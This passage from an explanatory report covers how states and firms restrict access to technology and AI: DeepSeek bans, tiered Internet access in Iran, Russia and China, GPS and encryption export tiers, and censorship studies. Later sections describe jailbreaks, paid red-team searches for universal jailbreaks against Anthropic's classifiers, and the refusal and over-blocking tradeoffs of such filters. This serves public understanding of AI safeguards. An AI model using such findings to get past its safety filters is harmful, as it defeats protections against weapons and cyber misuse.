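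Both papers measure only work recorded on GitHub over a short period, when ChatGPT was just four months old. Programmers who now hand whole tasks to AI systems would probably lose more from a similar order, but neither paper can show how much.

### Bans on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with a free app that quickly became popular abroad. The app sent users' data to China, and several governments restricted it within weeks. Most of these measures applied only to officials.

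| Government | Date | Measure | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | Everyone in the country, in principle |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | Suspension of new app downloads | New users of the app |
| Taiwan | From January 2025 | Ban in government agencies | Public employees at work |
| Texas | January 2025 | Ban on state government devices | State employees, on those devices |
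| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on federal government systems and devices | Federal employees, on those devices |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in public administration | Public employees at work |

Only the Italian order was a full block. In the last four cases, the state acted as an employer deciding which software its staff may use, as a bank might. An Australian official could still open the app on a private phone. Such a ban protects government documents, but it doesn't protect the public's privacy and isn't meant to. News reports that a country has "banned DeepSeek" often leave out this distinction.

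South Korea's measure falls between the two types. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

Even the Italian order covered DeepSeek's own service rather than its R1 model. The model's weights were already public, and companies elsewhere, including Microsoft, offered it from their own servers. That may be acceptable to a government worried about data going to China, but banning the app would achieve little if the concern were what the model can do.

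### The European Union's power over models

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request that the provider comply with its duties under the Act or reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has identified. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

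The law calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros. The Commission can also talk to the provider first and accept binding commitments instead.

For a hosted model, a withdrawal would work much like Italy's order in 2023. The provider would have to distinguish European users from others by location, which is easier than the nationality check that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal or recall could only stop new downloads.

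### Blocked by the state or withheld by the supplier

Users who can't open a chatbot may not know whether their government has blocked it or the company has refused to serve their country. *AI is blocked two ways*, an analysis by the censorship-tracking project Voidly, tried to separate the two causes. Its corrected version of 24 June 2026 attributed about 20 cases to each, where a case is one AI service being unavailable in one country.

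Companies mostly withhold chatbots, while governments mostly block Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights and datasets. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity are not offered by their suppliers in countries such as Iran, Russia, Cuba and Syria, which Voidly attributes to American sanctions and export controls. Voidly listed Hugging Face as blocked by the state in 16 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The other four state blocks were China's, against ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Perplexity.

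These figures are weak evidence. Voidly is reviewing the analysis because it relied partly on data that Voidly no longer accepts as proof of a block, including records of general Internet outages. Voidly now asks readers not to cite the numbers as current. The even split also depends on one website, Hugging Face. An earlier version left out the 16 Hugging Face blocks and counted only four state blocks, and if those 16 are wrong, the ratio returns to about 20 to 4. Some of the 16 could also be accidental, for example if Hugging Face shares addresses with a site that a government meant to block.

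Other sources confirm part of Voidly's claim. AI companies publish lists of the countries they serve, and OpenAI's omits China, Russia and Iran. Hugging Face confirmed to the news site Semafor in 2023 that China had blocked it. The claim about the other 15 countries rests on Voidly's own analysis.

Listing only one cause for each country and service also hides cases where both the government and the company restrict access. Voidly lists ChatGPT in China as a state block, but OpenAI doesn't offer the service there either, so lifting the block wouldn't give Chinese users access.

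## How have governments given some users more access than others?

A total shutdown also cuts off people whom the government wants online, such as exporters, academics and its own press officers. Governments can avoid this with an allowlist of either users or services. An allowlist of users gives particular people or organisations more of the Internet than everyone else gets, which requires an identity check. An allowlist of services keeps the same limited set of sites open for everybody, so it needs no identity check. However, someone has to vet each site, and a doctor who needs one unlisted foreign journal can't get an exception.

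### Iran's privileged users

Iran mainly gives fuller access to users it has listed. Filterwatch's *Tiered Internet* (2025) reports that officials first proposed a "legal VPN", an authorised way around the national filter, in March 2013. The plan stalled for lack of infrastructure, but exceptions to filtering spread anyway. Arab News' *Iran's internet blackout leaves millions isolated* reports that since at least 2013 the authorities have given officials, journalists and people close to the leadership "white SIM cards", which exempt a phone from filtering. In April 2018, after Iran banned the messaging app Telegram, a government committee approved unfiltered access for 100 journalists. The journalists had to give the culture ministry their identity details, employer and mobile number, according to *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026).

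Mobile operators began selling these exceptions in 2026. MCI launched "Internet Pro" on 25 February, three days before the wartime shutdown, and two other operators followed. Applicants need a business, an operating licence or a trader's card. According to Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026), the operator matches their national ID to the owner of the SIM card, checks their business papers and often assigns a fixed IP address, which makes their traffic easy to trace. Aceto and colleagues report that an earlier pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce also required applicants to appear in person and sign a pledge not to "misuse" the connection.

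Approved users do not all get the same access. Three Internet Pro customers told Filterwatch that in early April they could use WhatsApp but not Telegram. Saremifar describes separate profiles for researchers, traders, several kinds of journalist, and companies that need to connect to private networks abroad. One group of journalists can apparently use WhatsApp and another cannot. Researchers inferred these profiles, which are not a published policy, from what customers could reach.

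It is also unclear who decides which users get more access. The government's spokesperson said the Supreme National Security Council had approved Internet Pro, while the operator Irancell said operators have no role in setting access levels. Gulf News' *Digital bomb* reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian's office called unequal access unfair. In May a task force that Pezeshkian had created voted to restore international access for everyone, but a court suspended the order establishing the task force. Iran International's *Pezeshkian tells Qatar Iran ready for war-ending framework* reports that a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards argued that only the security council could lift restrictions it had imposed. ASL19's *Who Controls Iran's Internet?* (2026) adds that the court would have no power over the task force if the task force belonged to the security council. Applicants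 rejected by an operator therefore have no obvious place to appeal.

During Iran's two shutdowns in 2026, users without privileged access lost almost all foreign services. Between the shutdowns, an allowlist let the general public reach Google, ChatGPT, GitHub and some other foreign sites, but traffic stayed at about a quarter of its earlier level or below. Privileged access continued after the reopening in May. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) found that approved users could bypass the national filter while ordinary connections were deliberately delayed. Its *Network Monitoring July 2026* (2026) still described dropped connections and slow pages.

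The scheme soon led to favouritism and resale. Iran International's *Iran keeps loyal voices online as public faces record internet blackout* (2026) reports that on 10 March the government said it was giving special access to people who could promote its message online. Reports later emerged that Internet Pro SIM cards were being sold on the black market, and the head of the judiciary ordered an inquiry into corruption and discrimination. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026), based on interviews with ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran, reports that from the second week of the war informal sellers offered connection settings that reached the open Internet for 4 to 7 million rials a gigabyte. That was 40 to 70 times the pre-war price of getting around the filter, which was about 100,000 rials a gigabyte.

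Saremifar argues that these sales undermine the official security case. If an open connection endangers the country, charging about ten times the normal price doesn't make it safe. The government could answer that a customer who has shown an ID is less likely to be an attacker, but that would support Saremifar's explanation that the authorities mainly want to know who is using the connection.

Internet Pro probably reached few people during the shutdown. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), an analysis by IODA, a network-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, found slight rises in traffic from Irancell and in the use of Google Maps, which was closed to the general public. Both rises are consistent with Internet Pro, but its customers cannot be identified from either.

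### Russia's list of services

Russia mainly grants access to approved services rather than to approved users. When the authorities shut down mobile data, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones, these services keep working for anyone with a phone. The Digital Development Ministry published the first list in September 2025. It included government services, marketplaces, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger MAX, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). The ministry said users would not have to identify themselves, according to www1.ru (2025).

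The ministry decides which sites qualify, working with the security services. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said it used a ranking of the most popular sites and would include "all resources needed for life" (Interfax, *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites*, 2025). President Vladimir Putin later ordered that health platforms, the government services portal and electronic payments stay available (The Moscow Times, *Putin Orders FSB and Government to Make Critical Services Available*, 2026).

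The additions of April 2026 are hard to reconcile with the minister's description. They included a supermarket chain, but also the channel of the pro-government broadcaster Vladimir Solovyov and the website of Putin's political movement, the All-Russia People's Front, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026). Solovyov's channel may be popular enough to qualify, but few people need a political movement's website during an emergency. An allowlist of services can therefore favour some publishers over others even when it gives all readers the same access.

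Site owners can also abuse the list. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) cites an industry source who said some register as an online shop and later add a VPN. Address sharing, which makes blocklists block too much, also lets unapproved sites through this allowlist. In August the ministry asked hosting companies to move listed sites to separate blocks of addresses that unapproved sites could not use.

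The restrictions have lasted longer than an emergency measure would. According to *State control over the internet and digital platforms*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), mobile shutdowns affected 54 Russian regions in mid-November 2025, down from 65. The report adds that Ulyanovsk became the first region with a permanent shutdown that month, covering areas around military and government sites. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) cites monitoring data showing that only 30.5 per cent of mobile sessions in the district around Moscow were unrestricted by July 2026.

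### China's lines for companies

China filters foreign sites for the general public but lets companies lease private lines across the border. A multinational's staff in Shanghai can use such a line to reach the head office's network and the foreign services the company relies on. The industry ministry set the current terms in a January 2017 notice, which banned unapproved cross-border VPNs. Only licensed carriers may lease out the lines. In practice, these are the three state-owned companies that Poetranto says built most of China's network.

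To be eligible, a customer must therefore be an organisation with a business need and a contract. The carrier must keep a file on each customer and tell it that the line is only for internal office work. Customers may not use the line to sell Internet access. Individuals can't qualify, so they are left with the filtered Internet or an illegal VPN. The police can fine VPN users up to 15,000 yuan, and sellers can go to prison. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced one seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years.

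China also has a second tier of access, for visitors. A phone with a foreign SIM card normally sends its data through its home operator's network abroad, so a tourist can open sites that are blocked for Chinese subscribers.

### A weaker GPS signal for civilians

The United States once offered its Global Positioning System (GPS) at two levels of accuracy. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the US military deliberately made the satellites' clocks inaccurate and could also falsify the orbit data. A clock error of 100 billionths of a second put the measured distance out by about 30 metres. Receivers belonging to the US military and its allies held secret keys that let them remove the error.

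The United States used to deliberately add error to the GPS signals available to civilians. The official standard for civilian users was a horizontal position within 100 metres of the true one 95 per cent of the time. President Bill Clinton ended the policy on 1 May 2000. At a reference station in Kentucky, 95 per cent of positions had fallen within 45 metres of the true location, and on the first day without the added error they fell within 6.3 metres. This reduced the area a user had to search by a factor of (45 ÷ 6.3)², or about 51.

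By then civilians could already remove most of the deliberate error using differential GPS. In this method, a receiver at a known location compares its true position with the one the satellites indicate and broadcasts the difference, which nearby receivers subtract from their own readings. This worked because the deliberate error was almost the same for every receiver in an area, and it corrected natural errors too. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so the government was paying to correct an error it had itself added.

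The policy also hampered the military. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, American forces had too few military receivers and bought civilian ones, so the government temporarily switched the error off. By 2000 the military could deny GPS signals within a region instead of weakening them worldwide. Civilian industries wanted better accuracy, and Europe was planning its own system, Galileo. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

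### Shorter encryption keys for foreigners

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. During the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. From 1992 companies could easily export certain mass-market software if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version, using spare computer time.

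The limits were hard to enforce because software is easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters shipped the source code of a later version to Europe on paper and scanned it. Fortify, a free program from Australia, upgraded the export version of Netscape's browser to full-strength encryption. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption products, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 from 35 countries.

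American companies complained that export limits were losing them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. From the end of 1996, the government let companies export products with 56-bit keys, at first only if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it let them export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

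The weak versions outlived the rules. Many web servers, including American ones, still accepted "export-grade" encryption 15 years later so that they would work with old browsers. In March 2015 researchers showed how an attacker could exploit this in an attack called FREAK:

1. A browser asks a server for a strong connection.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
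3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, the old export limit for this type of encryption.
4. A flaw in the browser makes it accept the weak key.
5. The attacker breaks the key, which took a few hours of rented computing, and can then read or alter the traffic.

The limit was meant for foreigners, but it had also become a risk to the Americans it exempted. The website of the US National Security Agency was among those vulnerable. Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a related attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). After a week of preparatory computing, they could break individual connections in about a minute. The attack exposed 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

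### Which tiers lasted

| Case | Could the supplier tell users apart? | Could users copy the stronger version? | Substitutes | Favouritism or resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes, by national ID and SIM card | No, but they could resell connections | VPNs and satellite links, at high prices | Both |
| Russia | No need | No | VPNs hidden on listed sites | Signs of favouritism towards publishers |
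| China | Yes, by company contract | No | Illegal VPNs | Illegal VPN sales |
| GPS | Yes, by secret keys | No | Differential correction | Neither was a major problem |
| Encryption | Poorly | Yes | Foreign products and free software | Free copies left little to resell |

The US military could reliably tell GPS users apart with secret keys, but that was not enough to preserve Selective Availability, which made the civilian signal less accurate. The policy ended after ten years because civilians had found another way to get an accurate position. Military users still have a separate encrypted signal, though it no longer gives them an advantage in accuracy. This tier has lasted because the signal is harder to jam or fake, which matters greatly in combat, and because reserving it does not make the civilian signal less accurate.

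Copying weakened controls on encryption more than controls on network connections. Once one person abroad had the strong version of the encryption software, others could easily copy it, and the government could not withdraw it. A network operator has to carry every message and can stop at any time. In this respect, a hosted AI model resembles a network connection, while an open-weight model resembles the encryption software of the 1990s.

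A tier can last while substitutes exist, as long as they cost more or carry a greater risk. About 82 per cent of Iranian users rely on VPNs, according to a Tehran Chamber of Commerce report that Payande cites. Iran's tier survived because VPNs became expensive and unreliable when people most needed them. China makes substitutes riskier with fines and prison sentences. The United States had no comparable power over someone in Paris who downloaded a free encryption program.

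Favouritism and resale did not end any of these tiers. They angered the public in Iran, but they also gave operators and well-connected users a reason to keep the system. Filterwatch argues that Iran deliberately gives access to journalists, academics and businesses because they would otherwise be its most influential critics. China's leased lines similarly meet the needs of foreign companies that might object to the filter. American software companies had no such exemption for their foreign sales, so they kept lobbying against the export limits until the government relaxed them.

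## How well does content filtering work?

Two error rates measure how well a content filter works. Underblocking is the share of prohibited material that gets through, and overblocking is the share of legitimate material that the filter stops. Governments rarely publish either rate for their Internet filters, so researchers have studied the filters from outside, by submitting their own posts or by giving people a way around a filter and recording what they read. AI companies publish more figures, but most come from the companies' own tests of their products.

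### Filters in the network and on platforms

Some Internet providers filter with deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of data as well as its destination, although encryption hides most of those contents. Filtering can also vary within a country. Zhang and Sastry cite research on India, where the central government and the courts have ordered providers to block several thousand websites. The providers used different methods, and the researchers found only one, Jio, that inspected the server names on encrypted connections. A site that one customer can't open may therefore work for a neighbour with a different provider.

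Governments make platforms remove individual posts by holding the platforms legally responsible for what users publish. If a company can be fined for leaving a prohibited post online but not penalized for deleting a lawful one, it has a reason to delete too much. It may also have to guess what the government wants. Zhang and Sastry describe Chinese mobile games whose publishers largely maintain their own lists of forbidden keywords. Researchers could not tell whether the lists originally came from the government.

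### Which posts Chinese censors delete

In the best-known study of platform removal, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them. They then compared the posts that were later deleted with those that survived in 85 topic areas. Censors were no more likely to delete posts that harshly criticised the government than other posts. They concentrated on posts about events that could bring people together to act, including posts that supported the government.

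After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodine protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in China's Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors deleted many posts about it, according to Harvard Magazine. Only pornography and criticism of the censors drew heavy deletion at all times.

King and colleagues think the censors look for a burst of posts on one topic and identify the event behind it. If the event could lead to collective action, the censors delete every post in the burst. This rule is crude, but censors can apply it consistently because they don't have to interpret each post.

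The 2013 study missed posts that many sites held for review and never published, because outside observers can't see them. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) addressed this gap in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* with an experiment on 100 social media sites, including the three largest microblogs. According to *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, a summary by PDEL, a research lab at the University of California, San Diego, their assistants opened 200 accounts, wrote 1,200 different posts and assigned them to the accounts at random.

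King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese social media companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment used automated review, mostly by matching keywords. This review held back many posts but was poor at identifying those the government wanted to stop. Human censors corrected the results, usually within about a day. The experiment confirmed that posts about collective action were the main target, while posts criticising top leaders generally survived.

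A filter can miss a great deal and still serve its purpose. The Chinese government mainly wanted to prevent crowds from forming. Crowds take time to form, so a delay of several hours before deletion was often acceptable. The government could also accept the loss of many harmless posts, because users, rather than the government, lost out.

Both studies describe the early 2010s, and other researchers have questioned how widely the finding about criticism applies. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 data, accounting for topics on which the government had invited public comment. Officials who ask for criticism have a reason to leave it online, so their tolerance of it on those topics is weak evidence that they tolerate it on others.

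### What students read without the filter

A filter that is easy to get around may still work if few people want what it hides. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this by giving students at two Beijing universities uncensored Internet access.

They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 without telling them that the study involved access to blocked sites. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get around China's national filter, so Chen and Yang followed them separately. They assigned the other 1,476 at random:

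| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The tool normally cost $25 a month but was free for the students. It was fast and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites. Over the next two months, students could take four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that they could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. The tool's server recorded visits to foreign websites. In April 2017, 1,372 students completed the final survey.

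Free access on its own had little effect on what students read about politics. Only 55 per cent of the access-only group activated the tool. Of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86 per cent activated it within a week. The access-only group's active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, especially Google and YouTube, but fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news sites.

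The quizzes changed this, although the newsletters did not. During the quiz period, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times' Chinese edition, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23 per cent of the group later paid to renew their access. These students also became more sceptical of the government. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts the fall in trust at 21.3 per cent. Chen and Yang found no change in direct action such as protesting.

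Small payments would hardly have overcome fear, so fear was not the main reason the students had avoided foreign news. Chen and Yang conclude that the students underestimated the value of news they had never read. Their knowledge also spread slowly. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a censored event correctly if a roommate actively read foreign news and knew about the event.

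Chen and Yang used these results in a simple model of the student population, in which the filter survives even if many more students receive free access. If every student also receives the encouragement, however, enough of them read and share censored news to inform the whole population. The filter depends on low demand as well as on blocked sites, so a lasting rise in demand would weaken it.

The experiment has limits. The students were mostly from one of China's top universities, and 24 per cent of the original participants did not complete the final survey. Encryption also hid what students read on Twitter and Facebook, so they may have seen more political material than the records include.

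The results can be reconciled with the gateway effect that Hobbs and Roberts found after China blocked Instagram in 2014, when new VPN users began to read blocked political pages. A small share of a large group can still be many people. If two million people got a VPN and 5 per cent of them read political news, that would be 100,000 new readers.

Low demand helps much less when a filter is meant to keep dangerous knowledge from a few people. A government can limit political news if most citizens never look for it, but a filter against instructions for making weapons has to stop the few people who do look, and one complete answer may be enough to cause harm.

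### Training a model to refuse

A hosted AI model's most basic filter is its own training. After the model learns from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. This adds no separate checking step when people use the model, but it is often easy to get around. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards through prompting. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited questions in a field, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer.

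Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) showed that separate filters can stop most of the jailbreaks that a model's training does not. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. It then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86 per cent against a Claude model protected only by its training to 4.4 per cent with the classifiers added.

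The classifiers raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent. For a company that serves millions of people, the extra computing was a serious obstacle to using the system everywhere.

### Cheaper classifiers

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, described successors that need far less computing power. The new classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team first replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may look harmful in context.

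The exchange classifier was more accurate but used 50 per cent more computing power than the older design. The team therefore put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total. The first stage could be oversensitive because a false alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent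 about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the scores from both stages.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks using eight prohibited questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Test attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
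|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in extra computing. If the older design in this comparison increased computing by about 24 per cent, as the 2025 system did, the newest would increase it by less than 1 per cent.

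There is weaker evidence that the newest system is also the hardest to defeat. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would find one or none almost half the time. The newest system therefore seems at least comparable, but the test can't show that it is better. No tester found one attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

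Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from changes other than the new design, such as different training or thresholds. The 0.05 per cent also counts every request that the system would have refused in a month of real traffic, including those it was right to refuse.

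Even a successful jailbreak may make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, of which Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32 per cent with one jailbreak and 49 per cent with the other. The size of the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

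A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models whose only safeguards were added after their initial training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone provided it along with the request, for example through a search tool.

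This kind of filter is especially relevant to open-weight models, because its effect remains when users run the weights on their own machines. But the models in the study were much smaller than frontier models, and a larger model might infer some of what the filter removed. The method also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove specialised papers on dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, but much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it.

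### Error rates set by a government

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical targets for AI filters. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is mainly meant for public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 risks and describes how to test for them.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
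|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% contain none of the risks |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
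| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The questions that a model should refuse must cover 17 of the 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The full list does not specifically include weapons-making or hacking, although a general entry for content prohibited by law could cover both.

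The limit on wrongful refusals is unusual, because governments that require filtering often penalise only what gets through. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass the test by making its model refuse every question about politics.

The samples are large enough to identify a poor filter but too small to measure a good one precisely. A model passes the first test if it answers no more than 15 (5 per cent) of the 300 questions it should refuse. A model that would refuse 93 per cent of such questions overall would still pass about one time in ten.

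The 90 per cent pass mark for safe answers is in the main text of the standard, but the 95 and 5 per cent figures appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Translators at Georgetown University question how strictly China will enforce the tougher requirements. The standard also requires providers to detect prohibited requests and announce that they will take measures, such as suspending service, against users who repeatedly make them. This limits how often one account can try to get past the filter.

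### Why most stopped requests can be legitimate

A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions can give a misleading picture of ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it stops on average:

- harmful requests: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
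- legitimate requests: 9,999 × 0.005 = about 50

That is about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one (50 ÷ 0.95), even though both error rates look low. The ratio is

(1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*p* × *c*)

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the share of legitimate requests the classifier wrongly stops, and *c* the share of harmful requests it catches.

A classifier that only just met China's two refusal thresholds would stop 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stop 5 per cent of legitimate ones. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, it would stop about 526 legitimate requests for each harmful one. A real service would probably stop fewer legitimate requests, because many of the test questions concern sensitive subjects and most everyday requests don't. Anthropic's newest weapons classifier refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests. If it also caught 95 per cent of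 harmful ones, it would stop about four legitimate requests for each harmful one. Nobody outside the company can check this ratio without knowing how many requests are actually harmful.

The ratio also depends on who uses the service. If one request in 100 were harmful, the classifier in the example would stop about one legitimate request for every two harmful ones. Among carefully vetted users, where perhaps one request in a million is harmful, it would stop more than 5,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one. This is a reason to filter trusted partners less strictly, if the vetting works.

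A ratio of 53 to 1 can still be acceptable. If a wrongful stop delays someone by a minute and a missed request could help cause many deaths, the filter is easily worth having. It probably isn't worth having if the harmful requests are for something minor, such as a pirated film.

### Defensive and offensive cyber requests

Cybersecurity is particularly difficult for classifiers because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model to look for a flaw in the hospital's login page and write a short program to prove that the flaw is real. She needs the proof to show that the problem is urgent and, later, to check that the repair works. An intruder could send the same request. The two differ in whether they have permission to test the system, which a classifier can't reliably determine from the text.

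A question about making a nerve agent is easier to judge than one about finding flaws in code, because very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Millions of programmers look for flaws in code as part of their ordinary work, so a strict cyber filter will block many of them, while a narrow one will let through some requests from attackers.

An average error rate also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose 1 per cent of legitimate requests concern security work, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of all legitimate requests. If all its mistakes fall on security work, the filter blocks half of those requests (0.5 ÷ 1), while most other users never notice the filter.

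Anthropic added a stricter classifier before Fable 5 returned in July 2026, accepting that it would block more legitimate requests. To help cyber defenders without loosening the filter for everyone, a company needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and which systems they are allowed to test.

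## How did the United States withdraw and restore two AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The company rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. At launch, Anthropic was already filtering content for the public and restricting access to the less filtered version.

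An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show officials a new model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

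### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

The Commerce Department's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

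This was an access restriction. Americans in the United States could keep using both models, and Anthropic could apply for licences to serve foreigners and users abroad. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter directed Anthropic to the Commerce Department's usual online portal for licence applications.

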